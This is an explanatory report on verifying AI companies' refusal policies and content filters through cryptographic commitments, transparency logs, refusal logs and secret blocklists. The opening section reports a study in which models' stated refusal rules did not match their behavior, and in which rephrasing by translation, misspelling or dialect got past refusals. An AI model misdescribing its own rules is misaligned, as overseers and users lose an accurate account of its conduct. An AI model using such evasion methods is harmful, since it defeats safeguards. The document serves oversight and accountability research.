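Mittal asked each model five questions about its policy in each of 45 categories, including when it refuses, when it complies and whether the phrasing of a request matters. A judge model then sorted the stated rules into types. "Absolute" rules allow no exceptions, "conditional" rules list circumstances in which the model will help, and "adaptive" rules also depend on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. Rules too vague to test counted as "opaque". In separate conversations that did not mention the rules, Mittal gave the models prompts from three public test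 collections, producing 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable cases in which the model's behavior matched its stated rule.

| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0% | 0.245 |

DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The four models' stated rules were of the same type in only 5 of the 45 categories. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of versions altered by translation, misspelling, dialect and similar changes.

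The numbers probably overstate the inconsistency somewhat. Mittal acknowledges that the questionnaire may push models toward firmer rules than they would otherwise state. Mittal also describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the models under test, although it was one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 156 of the 180 classifications, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

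The study's more basic limit for quiet widening is that its scores do not measure how often a model refuses something it had said it would answer. All 14,072 mismatches came from the collection of harmful prompts, for which every testable rule predicted a refusal. Mittal therefore found models refusing less than they had claimed, which is a failure of the at-least kind.

The study also shows that an outsider can easily mistake one layer for another. Mittal reached the models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. When that filter blocked a prompt before o4-mini could answer, Mittal recorded a refusal by the model. An unknown share of o4-mini's high score may therefore be due to Microsoft's filter. Mittal never asked the model to describe that filter's rules, and it may not have had access to them.

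### Would publishing the rules help people evade them?

Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this secret. Willison records that Anthropic defended its hidden limits on Fable 5 partly by arguing that people can probe visible safeguards. The messaging service Signal gave a similar reason for withholding one component that detects spam campaigns, though it publishes the rest of the code for its apps and servers. In *Improving first impressions on Signal*, jimio (2021) explained that spammers "would just read it and adjust their tactics". Encryption can stay secure when everyone knows how it works, but spam detection relies on patterns that spammers can avoid once they know them.

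The argument for secrecy is strong for a classifier's weights. With a copy of them, an attacker could test millions of phrasings on his own computer until one scored below the threshold, and the company would see none of the attempts. If he knew the exact threshold, he would know when to stop. Labeled training examples could show him which tricks the company had not thought of.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for categories and notices. Someone seeking help with ransomware already expects a refusal and learns little from seeing ransomware on a list. Anthropic published a long list of prohibited cyber uses, apparently because it judged the benefit to be worth the risk. Notices do show attackers which side of the boundary a request fell on, but Anthropic displays them for biology and cybersecurity, where it fears misuse most, and later extended them to AI development. The company would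 struggle to argue that less dangerous subjects need more secrecy.

A company can therefore publish its categories, tell users when a filter has acted, and keep its weights and thresholds private. It can also publish commitments to the private files, which are short values that tie the company to a specific version of each file without revealing it. Signal took part of this approach in 2021, when it promised to keep the interfaces to its spam code public and the secret part as small as possible. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same conflict between secrecy and openness for lists of harmful links and files. It proposes that a few privileged auditors should see the secret list, while anyone else, such as a judge or a journalist, could check a complaint using the record that a user hands over.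 Checking complaints depends on notifying users, because a user who never learns of a block has no reason to complain.

Signal's secret spam code is more limited than an AI company's classifier. Signal encrypts messages so that its servers cannot read them, and the code has to rely on behavior, such as how often other users report an account. Even a malicious version could not block messages for criticizing a government. An AI classifier has access to the whole conversation, so keeping its weights secret hides much more power, and the company's commitments have to make up for some of that.

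Outsiders can only partly track changes to a threshold that a company keeps secret. If the company commits to the file containing the threshold and later replaces the threshold, it has to publish a new value or leave the old one visibly out of date. A new value shows that the file changed, but not whether the threshold went up or down. To learn that, outsiders need a checkable explanation from the company or an auditor who has seen both versions of the file.

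## What does a cryptographic commitment prove?

When a company opens a commitment, it proves that the file it shows is identical to the one it had when it published the commitment. This stops the company from rewriting a policy after a complaint and claiming that the text always read that way, but it does not prove that the company ever used the file.

### Making and opening a commitment

A plain hash would commit a company to a file's contents, but it would not keep a short file secret, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. Suppose a company published the SHA-256 hash of a file containing only its threshold, written to two decimal places. There are 101 possible files, from 0.00 to 1.00, and a laptop would find the right one in well under a second. Likewise, a journalist who suspected a short policy such as "Decline questions about the strike" could hash thousands of likely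 wordings and see whether one matched.

To prevent this, the company attaches a random string r to the file m before hashing it. It publishes the hash, C = H(m, r), and keeps m and r secret. To open the commitment, it gives the recipient both, and the recipient checks that H(m, r) equals C. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction with SHA-256 and a string of 256 random bits. Guessing the threshold no longer helps, because the guesser would also need r, which has about 10^77 possible values.

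A commitment needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody who lacks r can learn anything useful about m from C, so the company's secrets stay protected. Binding means that the company cannot find a different file m′ and a string r′ for which H(m′, r′) also equals C, so it cannot later pass off another file as the one it committed to.

If the company commits to an unchanged file again with a new random string r, it gets a completely different C. A new C is therefore evidence of a changed file only if the company has promised to leave the old commitment in place until the file changes.

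### Four files under one root

Suppose the company wants to commit to four files at once: its policy text, its labeling guide (the instructions for deciding which training examples count as harmful), its classifier's weights, and its threshold. It commits to each file with a separate random string, then joins the four commitments in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values below it.

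| Step | What the company computes |
|---|---|
| Commit to each file | C₁ = H(policy, r₁), C₂ = H(guide, r₂), C₃ = H(weights, r₃), C₄ = H(threshold, r₄) |
| Join the commitments in pairs | A = H(C₁, C₂), B = H(C₃, C₄) |
| Join the pairs | R = H(A, B) |

The company publishes only R, the root, which is 64 characters long. Changing a letter in any of the four files would change it.

Six months later, an auditor asks to see the labeling guide. The company hands over the guide, r₂, C₁ and B. The auditor hashes the guide with r₂ to get C₂, hashes C₁ with C₂ to get A, hashes A with B, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, this is the guide the company committed to. Cryptographers call this selective opening. The auditor never receives the policy, the weights or the threshold, and cannot work them out from C₁ and B, because the random strings still hide them.

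Suppose the original guide included an instruction to mark questions about protest tactics as incitement, and the company shows the auditor a version without that line. The altered text produces a different C₂, which changes A and the root. To hide the change, the company would have to find a false r₂, C₁ or B that makes the calculation produce R, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The auditor cannot work out the original text from the mismatch. The mismatch could also have an innocent cause, such as a copy with different line breaks, so the company has to keep exact copies of everything it commits to.

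The company could just as easily publish four separate commitments for four files, but a tree is more useful for large collections. If the company put a million labeled training examples in a tree, it would still publish a single root, and opening one example would take only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. An auditor could then pick 500 examples at random and read their labels. If the company had mislabeled 1% of the million, the sample would contain at least one bad label more than 99% of the time. But if it had secretly added 100 examples about a strike at one of its suppliers, the sample would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time.

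### Secret rules and secret court orders

In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), a law review article about automated decisions, Joshua Kroll and his co-authors proposed using commitments to oversee secret rules. For example, if the US tax authority published the signs it treats as evidence of evasion, cheats would learn to avoid them. But taxpayers still have a legitimate interest in knowing that the authority fixed its rules in advance and applies the same ones to everybody, which the article calls procedural regularity.

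In this design, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to its policy, the facts of a case and the outcome. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed policy, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed outcome, without revealing anything else about the computation's secret inputs. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the decision-maker to open the commitments and can then check them.

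The design can prove that an organization followed a rule it had already fixed, but not that the rule was fair. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes on their own, because bias often originates in society, not in the code. Similarly, a company could commit to a politically slanted labeling guide for its content filter, follow it faithfully, and pass every check.

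Goldwasser and Park extended the approach in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) to cases where both the rules and the records are secret, with US foreign intelligence surveillance in mind. Frankle and colleagues then designed a system for the more ordinary surveillance orders that US law enforcement agencies use to get people's data from technology companies. Google alone received 27,850 data requests from these agencies in 2016. Judges often seal the orders so that suspects do not find out, and many orders stay sealed indefinitely because the courts forget about them.

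Under the proposal, a judge who issues a sealed order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public can then see that a sealed order exists and when to ask for it, and can check that a judge approved the agency's request, without learning whose data the agency wanted.

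Frankle and colleagues built and timed the proofs. One shows that two commitments have the same contents, such as an email address that appears in both the order and the request. It is 287 bytes long, and anyone can check it in a few milliseconds. An AI company could use the same method to prove that this month's threshold equals last month's, even if it had published a new commitment with a new random string.

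They also suggest extending the method to other relations, such as "less than", which would let a company prove that it had not lowered its threshold while keeping the number secret. The proof would be meaningful only if the classifier stayed the same, because a retrained classifier can give the same input a different score. The messages in their tests were no longer than 1,232 bytes, which is enough for a threshold or a paragraph of policy but far too small for a classifier's weights.

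Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make log entries match real events. Their design relies partly on the participants watching each other. If an agency logs one request and sends the company a different one, the company can tell the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing. An AI company is in much the same position as two colluding participants, because it writes the policy, trains the classifier and runs the servers itself.

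### Proofs of training

Opening the labeling guide shows an auditor what the company told its labelers, but not what the classifier learned. A proof of training provides some of that missing evidence. It is a zero-knowledge proof that certain weights came from running a declared training procedure on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it so that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know such a dataset and a model derived from it.

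Proving that a classifier was trained on a committed dataset is the nearest a company can come to committing to the classifier's target, because what the classifier catches depends on its labeled examples. If training starts from public or random weights and the proof covers every step, it would also show that the company didn't secretly add examples from outside that dataset.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind, built for image classifiers and a small film recommender. The company commits to its data, proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. It can then answer questions about the hidden data or weights and prove that the answers are correct. One demonstration, a censorship audit, estimated where a particular film ranked among the recommender's choices, so that a user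 who suspected the service of suppressing it could check. The audit cost $0.42 for an estimate accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1. But the user has to name the film, so an audit like this cannot search for censorship that nobody suspects.

Language models are far larger, and training is harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often involves randomness, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that trains only some small added matrices. Their models had 3 billion to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), and generating the commitments took another 156 to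 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

Proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. At that ratio, no company will prove the months-long training of a leading model. Proving the fine-tuning of a classifier is more realistic. At 122 seconds per step, proving one pass through 50,000 labeled examples would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, or nearly 3,900 if the company had to regenerate all the commitments at every step. If it could prove the steps in parallel, a few hundred GPUs would finish in a day.

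*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the speeds are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of its model as not reported. The system also commits to a list of data sources with a quota for each, and proves that training stayed within the quotas. A company could adapt this to show that all of a classifier's training examples came from its declared categories. The company would still assign each example to a category, so it could label political speech as incitement.

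Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of the overhead of proving every training step by checking only a random selection. Their software keeps a chained record of the training, with a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step and hashes of the data. It re-runs the selected steps to see whether they give the recorded results. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a training run at the largest size, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory needed. A checker can use the record to test whether the trainer used or left out a particular example.

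However, the fast version depends on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption is weakest when the trainer is a company with excellent engineers and a reason to cheat.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test score, which is narrower than the "proof of training" in its title. The company commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the company proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the commitment comes first, the company cannot adjust the model to suit the test. With a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for models with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller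 models took another two to three and a half minutes, but this is needed only once per model.

Liang and colleagues estimated these proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete audit might take longer. More importantly, the proof does not cover training or reveal anything about the training data. An auditor could use the method to check how a committed classifier scores a set of political texts, but a harmless result would not show what else the company had trained it to catch.

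Even a full proof of training does not show who chose the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authentic dataset and says earlier work on proofs of training does too. It excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the data. But an AI company chooses the examples for its own classifier. If it labeled criticism of its products as harmful and trained on those labels, its proof of training would still be valid, and someone would have to read the dataset to discover what it had done.

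### How scope can grow under an unbroken commitment

A commitment fixes the characters in a file, but not how people interpret them. If a committed policy bans "content that undermines public trust", the company can start applying it to complaints about a hospital, and the commitment will still open correctly because the text hasn't changed. Correcting a typo changes the hash, just as adding a category does, so a new commitment doesn't necessarily mean that the filter's scope has widened.

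Committing to a classifier's weights and threshold leaves much less room for reinterpretation than committing to a policy, because the same weights and threshold should give the same result for the same input. But weights are much harder to read, and inspecting them cannot in general rule out hidden behavior.

The company may also never open its commitment. It could publish 64 random characters, or delete r, and nobody would know until someone demanded the file. The simplest proof that Frankle and colleagues built shows that whoever published a commitment knows its contents, so the company couldn't pass off random characters as a commitment. But the proof can't stop the company from deleting or withholding the contents later. *Accountable algorithms* suggests that an oversight body could punish the company and assume the worst about the missing file, much as courts can when a party destroys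 evidence. This works only if an oversight body has the power to demand the file.

Finally, a root covers only the files in its tree. A company could open every file on request and still run a filter it never committed to, such as Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. It could also build two trees, one with a slanted labeling guide and one with a clean guide, and give a regulator the root of one and everyone else the root of the other. Both roots would open correctly, so the regulator and the public would have to compare the roots they received to catch this. Comparing them is easier if the company must enter every root in a public, append-only log.

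## What can a public log of changes reveal?

A public log can show that a company changed one of its committed files, when it did so, and that nobody has rewritten the record since, but not a change that the company never entered. Web browsers largely solved that problem for website certificates by rejecting any that come without evidence of logging, but AI filters have no equivalent safeguard.

### Tree heads and proofs

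A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries. If the operator alters or removes an old entry, people who kept copies can detect it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a log for website certificates and notes that the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes that lets a company commit to many files under one root. The log hashes each entry with a zero byte in front of it, and hashes each pair of values with a byte of value one in front:

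leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)  node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The symbol ‖ means "joined end to end". The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

The operator periodically signs a tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root. People can then request two kinds of proof from the log. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree, and consists of the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

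Suppose an AI company logs a new version of its refusal policy in January, March, June and September. In November it replaces the March entry with a milder text. Real hashes have 64 characters, so the table uses invented four-character ones.

| | Honest log | Log with the March entry altered |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf hashes | 3f9a, 71c0, b82e, 04d5 | 3f9a, e6b3, b82e, 04d5 |
| January and March joined | 9d17 | 52fc |
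| June and September joined | c3a8 | c3a8 |
| Root | 6e40 | 18b9 |

A journalist saved the tree head from March, when the log had two entries and the root was 9d17. The altered log's tree head now has four entries and the root 18b9. She asks for a consistency proof between the two, which is the single hash c3a8. She hashes 9d17 and c3a8 together and gets 6e40 instead of 18b9. The operator cannot feasibly find another value that combines with 9d17 to give 18b9. She also has two tree heads, both signed by the operator, that cannot belong to the same append-only log, so the operator cannot easily deny what happened. If nobody had kept an old tree head, the alteration would have gone unnoticed.

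The proofs stay small as the log grows. For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes (640 bytes) and a consistency proof needs at most 21. Doubling the number of entries raises each limit by one hash.

New entries may take a while to appear. When the log accepts an entry, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed maximum delay. The tree head it shows can also be as old as that delay, so an entry can stay hidden for up to twice the maximum delay. A company could use a changed filter for that time before outsiders could notice.

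### Split views and witnesses

The journalist can check only the log that she sees. An operator could show her one log and other people another, each passing every test above, just as a company could give a regulator one root and the public another. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues accept that their design does not prevent it, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

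A split view is risky for the operator because once the two logs differ in a single entry, no consistency proof can connect them, so the operator can never merge them again. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF about logs of the encryption keys used for messaging, calls the result "permanent and easily detectable". But detection is easy only if people on different sides of the split compare tree heads, a practice known as gossip. Few chatbot users would do this, and a government that controls a country's networks could block the comparison.

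Witnesses make the comparison before the user sees the tree head. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. The user's software then rejects any tree head with too few countersignatures. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes this as a way to give all users of a log the same view of its history.

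The protection depends on how many countersignatures the software requires. If there are n witnesses and the software requires k of them to sign, two conflicting tree heads can both pass only if at least 2k − n witnesses signed both. With five witnesses, the operator would need one dishonest witness if the software requires three countersignatures, and three if it requires four. This assumes that everyone relies on the same five witnesses. If the regulator's software accepted countersignatures from one group of witnesses and the public's from another, the operator could show each group a different log without any witness breaking the rules.

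Monitors download every new entry, check that the entries produce the signed root, and look for anything suspicious. An AI company's log would need monitors as well as witnesses, because witnesses don't read the entries and would countersign a log that contained a new ban on criticizing the company.

Witness networks are still developing. According to transparency.dev's witness page, Google's test witnesses are running, but Google is still preparing one for production use. A-SIT, an Austrian center for information security, also covers gossip and blockchain-based methods in its overview of defenses against split views.

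### How logs exposed bad web certificates

The best evidence that transparency logs work comes from website certificates. A bank's website presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and a mistake by any one can put every site at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack motivated the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organizations. The logs let a site's owner find out about a bad certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

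In 2015 Google found in a public log a google.com certificate that it had not ordered. The issuer was Symantec, whose certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones at the start of that year. Symantec investigated and concluded that mistakes in its testing were to blame, according to *Misissued certificates* by Opera, a browser maker that was also affected.

Symantec first admitted to 23 unauthorized test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable ones with a few minutes' work in the public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that were never registered. Its first count had included less than 1% of the total. Symantec had failed to find the rest in its own records, and nothing in Sleevi's account suggests that it was hiding them. Outsiders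 could still use the logs to see that the count was wrong.

Google used its control of the Chrome browser to make Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016. After people found more improper certificates in January 2017, Google decided to remove Chrome's trust in Symantec's old infrastructure completely by October 2018. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the timetable and notes that Symantec intended to sell the business to its competitor DigiCert.

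Other authorities complied because browsers gradually stopped accepting unlogged certificates. In 2015, Chrome began to require logging for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type, but unlogged ones lost only their premium status. It then required logging for all certificates issued after April 30, 2018 (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Firefox began enforcing logging on desktop computers in February 2025, with version 135 (Keeler, 2025). Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates for uses other than browsers until a newer Chrome policy required them to log all public website certificates by June 15, 2026, according to DigiCert. Full coverage took more than a decade, even though browser makers could shut an authority out of the market.

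A public log can also fail because nobody reads it carefully enough. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All 12 appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs some of those logs and sells a monitoring service, yet it learned of the certificates only when outsiders reported them in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

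Cloudflare wrote that it had "failed three times". Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not built good enough filters for the large number of alerts it would have received, and because of this noise it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. It called the discovery lucky because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require proof that a certificate was logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked with that software.

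AI filters lack two things that made certificate logs effective. First, a browser receives the certificate itself and can reject it before showing the page, whereas a chatbot user receives only an answer and cannot tell which prompt or classifier the company used to produce it. In some newer systems, though, the user's device checks that the server's software is in a public log before sending anything. Second, Google could recognize a wrong certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered, but nobody outside an AI company has a similar list of the filters that ought to exist.

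### Logging each version of a filter

An AI company could still log each new version of its policy, system prompts, classifiers and thresholds. Each entry would name the component and include either its text or a cryptographic commitment to it. The log would receive perhaps a few dozen entries a week.

A public log would have helped with several of the disputed cases from 2025 and 2026. If Anthropic had logged the hash of Fable 5's original system card on the day of release, anyone with an old copy could prove it was genuine, including the passage on hidden limits that the company later removed. When users complained that Google had tightened Gemini's filters in August 2026, a log with separate entries for the model, the classifiers and the thresholds would have shown which had changed that week, though not whether Google meant to block more.

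A log could also show whether the company is keeping its record up to date, which readers of xAI's published prompts cannot tell. A company could promise to log a signed statement every week, even if the statement only said "no change". The company would then have to keep its promise, leave a visible gap or sign a false statement. Laurie and colleagues similarly require log operators to sign the same root again with a fresh timestamp when no new entries arrive.

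A standard for this kind of log already exists. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. The IETF published this design, known as SCITT, as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The company signs a statement and submits it to a log, which returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. If the file is too large or sensitive to share, the company can submit a statement about its hash.

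Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement in a log shows who made it, not that it is true, and that a company can log some of its statements and withhold others. They advise people to reject any statement that has no receipt from a log they trust. A business can follow that advice when it downloads software, but a chatbot user never receives the classifier and so has nothing to reject.

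SCITT also requires a log operator to enter its own acceptance policy in the log, apply the most recently logged version, and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. A similar rule would suit AI companies, which could promise to apply only their most recently logged refusal policy. Auditors would find this promise much harder to test, because users' conversations are private and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

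SCITT allows one exception to the append-only rule. If someone steals an operator's signing key, the operator may roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. A dishonest operator could invent a theft to remove an embarrassing entry. Monitors with full copies of the log would see which entries had disappeared, but they might struggle to prove that the theft never happened.

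The largest practical problem would probably be too many harmless entries, since every corrected typo would add one. The same problem defeated Cloudflare. The company could help by signing a short description of each change, such as "retrained on new biology examples, no new categories". Nobody could verify the description from the log alone, but the company could never withdraw it, and a leaked file or a later audit could prove it false.

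### Logging each refusal

A more ambitious proposal is to log every request and what happened to it. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) sets out a format for such a log, most recently in a draft dated October 24, 2026. The draft says it was motivated by an incident in January 2026, when it says Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Kamimura therefore wanted companies to be able to prove that they had refused requests, which supports an at-least guarantee.

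When a request arrives, the system creates an entry called ATTEMPT. It must do this before any safety check begins, so that it cannot decide whether to record a request after seeing how the check turns out. The entry contains the time, the type of input and a hash of the prompt, but never the prompt itself. The system later adds exactly one outcome that refers back to the attempt: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for an answer, or ERROR for a technical failure. The totals must then satisfy

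attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 950 generations and 7 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, so three attempts are still in progress or the system failed to record their outcomes. The log operator does not check these totals, so auditors have to. Auditors also need the log's tree heads to detect deletions, because the totals would still match if a company deleted an attempt together with its outcome.

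Nobody outside Kamimura's organization is known to have adopted the format, and the October draft lists no external implementations. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted an evidence file in this format. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The same was true of Kamimura's January 2026 version. Kamimura's organization has published a trial version of related software but has not assessed it against the draft.

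The format would also be poor at revealing quiet widening, as the entries for a few cases show.

| What happens to the request | What the log records |
|---|---|
| A classifier blocks it under a new, secret category | DENY, with the category optional |
| The system sends it to a weaker model | GENERATE |
| The company secretly weakens the answer | GENERATE |
| The model itself writes a polite refusal | DENY or GENERATE, depending on how the company labels it |
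| The company skips the log for this request | Nothing |

The log would have recorded responses affected by Fable 5's hidden limits as successful generations, and visible fallback would look much the same. The format has an optional field for the model's name, but that field is in the ATTEMPT entry, which the system creates before it decides whether to fall back. The log could therefore list Fable as the model for an answer that Opus wrote, unless the company added a field of its own.

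A secret category would raise the number of denials, but if it were small, its denials could not be told apart from honest mistakes. Sorting the denials by subject could expose it, but the category field is optional and each company can define its own categories. Kamimura's sample list has 11 categories, including terrorist content, copyright violation and "OTHER", but not political speech. A company that used this list could therefore record a political block under "OTHER".

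The policy field is also optional. In Kamimura's example, it contains the name "content-safety-v2", which the company could keep while rewriting the policy.

The log stores only hashes of prompts, so a reader cannot see what people asked but can guess a prompt, hash it and search for a match. Kamimura treats this as an attack on users' privacy and suggests limiting access to the log and the rate of searches. The same method would let a researcher check whether users in another country had been refused an answer to "Who organized the strike?", but only if they had typed exactly those words. Adding a random string to each prompt before hashing it would protect users better but prevent this kind of research.

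The most serious gap, which Kamimura acknowledges, is that some requests may never be logged. An earlier version of the draft claimed that creating the ATTEMPT entry first "prevents" selective logging, but the October version claims only that an attempt with no outcome is detectable. Secure hardware could provide evidence that the logging program ran, though Kamimura points out that this would not show that every request passed through it. The draft also offers no protection if the AI company and the log operator work together, so a company that ran its own log would need independent witnesses.

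### The cost at a billion requests a day

A service with a billion requests a day would create two billion entries, or about 23,000 a second. Kamimura's sample entries, with their shortened hashes written out in full, take about 560 bytes for an attempt and 290 for a denial. Signatures bring the total to roughly one kilobyte per request, or a terabyte a day. If the company kept the entries for five years, as Kamimura suggests for the strictest deployments, it would accumulate about 1.8 petabytes. A more compact encoding would reduce this considerably.

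A company that runs large AI models could afford the storage. A monitor could keep up, since a terabyte a day is about 93 megabits per second, which a fast office connection can carry. The volume would barely affect witnesses, because they handle only tree heads and consistency proofs. An inclusion proof for one entry among a day's two billion takes 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. Among a year's entries, it takes 40 hashes.

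Privacy would be a greater obstacle than cost. A public list of the exact time of every request, with optional codes that link requests from the same person, would reveal a lot about people's habits even if it left out what they wrote. The company could avoid this by keeping the entries private and publishing one root a day, along with the number of entries it covers. Kamimura allows daily registration in basic deployments, but this would give the company up to a day to drop or rewrite entries before committing to them.

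Two changes would make a refusal log more useful against quiet widening. The company could replace the optional policy name in its public log with a compulsory hash of the policy and classifier versions, and it could give every user a receipt for the ATTEMPT entry as soon as their request arrived. A user whose request was refused could then prove that the company had received it, demand the recorded outcome, and see which version of the filter the company claimed to have used. The user would still not know what that version was built to catch, because the log would contain only its hash.

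## Can a secret blocklist be shown to hold only what it should?

A secret blocklist can be verified only to a limited extent. Outside groups can vouch for it without publishing it, and its owner can prove that a particular item is not on it. But the public cannot confirm that every entry belongs there without trusting somebody who has looked. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for lists of known child abuse images, which nobody can lawfully publish. Cleanfeed relied on a similar list of web addresses.

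### How a phone can search a list it cannot read

An ordinary cryptographic hash is poor at recognizing pictures, because resizing a photo or saving it again gives an unrelated value. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which give similar values for pictures that look alike. A very simple one shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 bits, while an unrelated photo would differ in about 32. The software reports a match if few enough bits differ.

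*SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted services, describes how these lists grew. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children began collecting hashes of abuse images in the early 2000s. It sped up this collection in 2008 after adopting PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash still widely used.

The hashes have to stay secret as well as the images. Anyone with the list could keep altering an image until it no longer matched, and Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that people can work backward from some perceptual hashes toward the original picture. Scheffler and Mayer point out that, because of this secrecy, users cannot readily verify that a service is looking only for what it claims.

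A service that can read its users' photos compares them with the blocklist on its own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient can read what they exchange. Client-side scanning moves the comparison to the user's device, typically before encryption, as *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) explains. The device then needs to search the list without reading it, a problem cryptographers call private set intersection.

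In the version that Thomas and colleagues use, the service has a secret number B. It raises every hash on the list to the power B, scrambles the results further, and sends them to the device. To check a photo with hash h, the device picks a random number A, and the two sides compute:

device sends h^A → service returns h^(AB) → device removes A and gets h^B

The device scrambles h^B in the same way and looks for the result in the list. The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover A or B from these values. The service therefore learns nothing about the photo, and the device learns only whether this one photo is on the list. The exchange doesn't restrict what the service puts on the list. If the service added a photograph of a protest, the protocol would find copies of it as reliably as copies of any other listed image.

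### Apple's plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos against such a list before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the method, a new variant of private set intersection in which Apple, not the phone, would learn about matches. Apple would learn about them only after an account had passed a threshold, which it planned to set initially at 30 photos.

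Apple could tell from its server only that it had no reason to flag an account below the threshold, according to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021). Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could decrypt versions of the matching photos. It would check them with a second, independent perceptual hash before an employee looked at them, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. The phone received no information about the result in either case.

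Apple offered two safeguards against improper entries. The list would include only hashes that at least two child safety organizations, working under different governments, had submitted independently. Apple would also publish a root hash of the encrypted list, so that users could compare it with the one on their phones.

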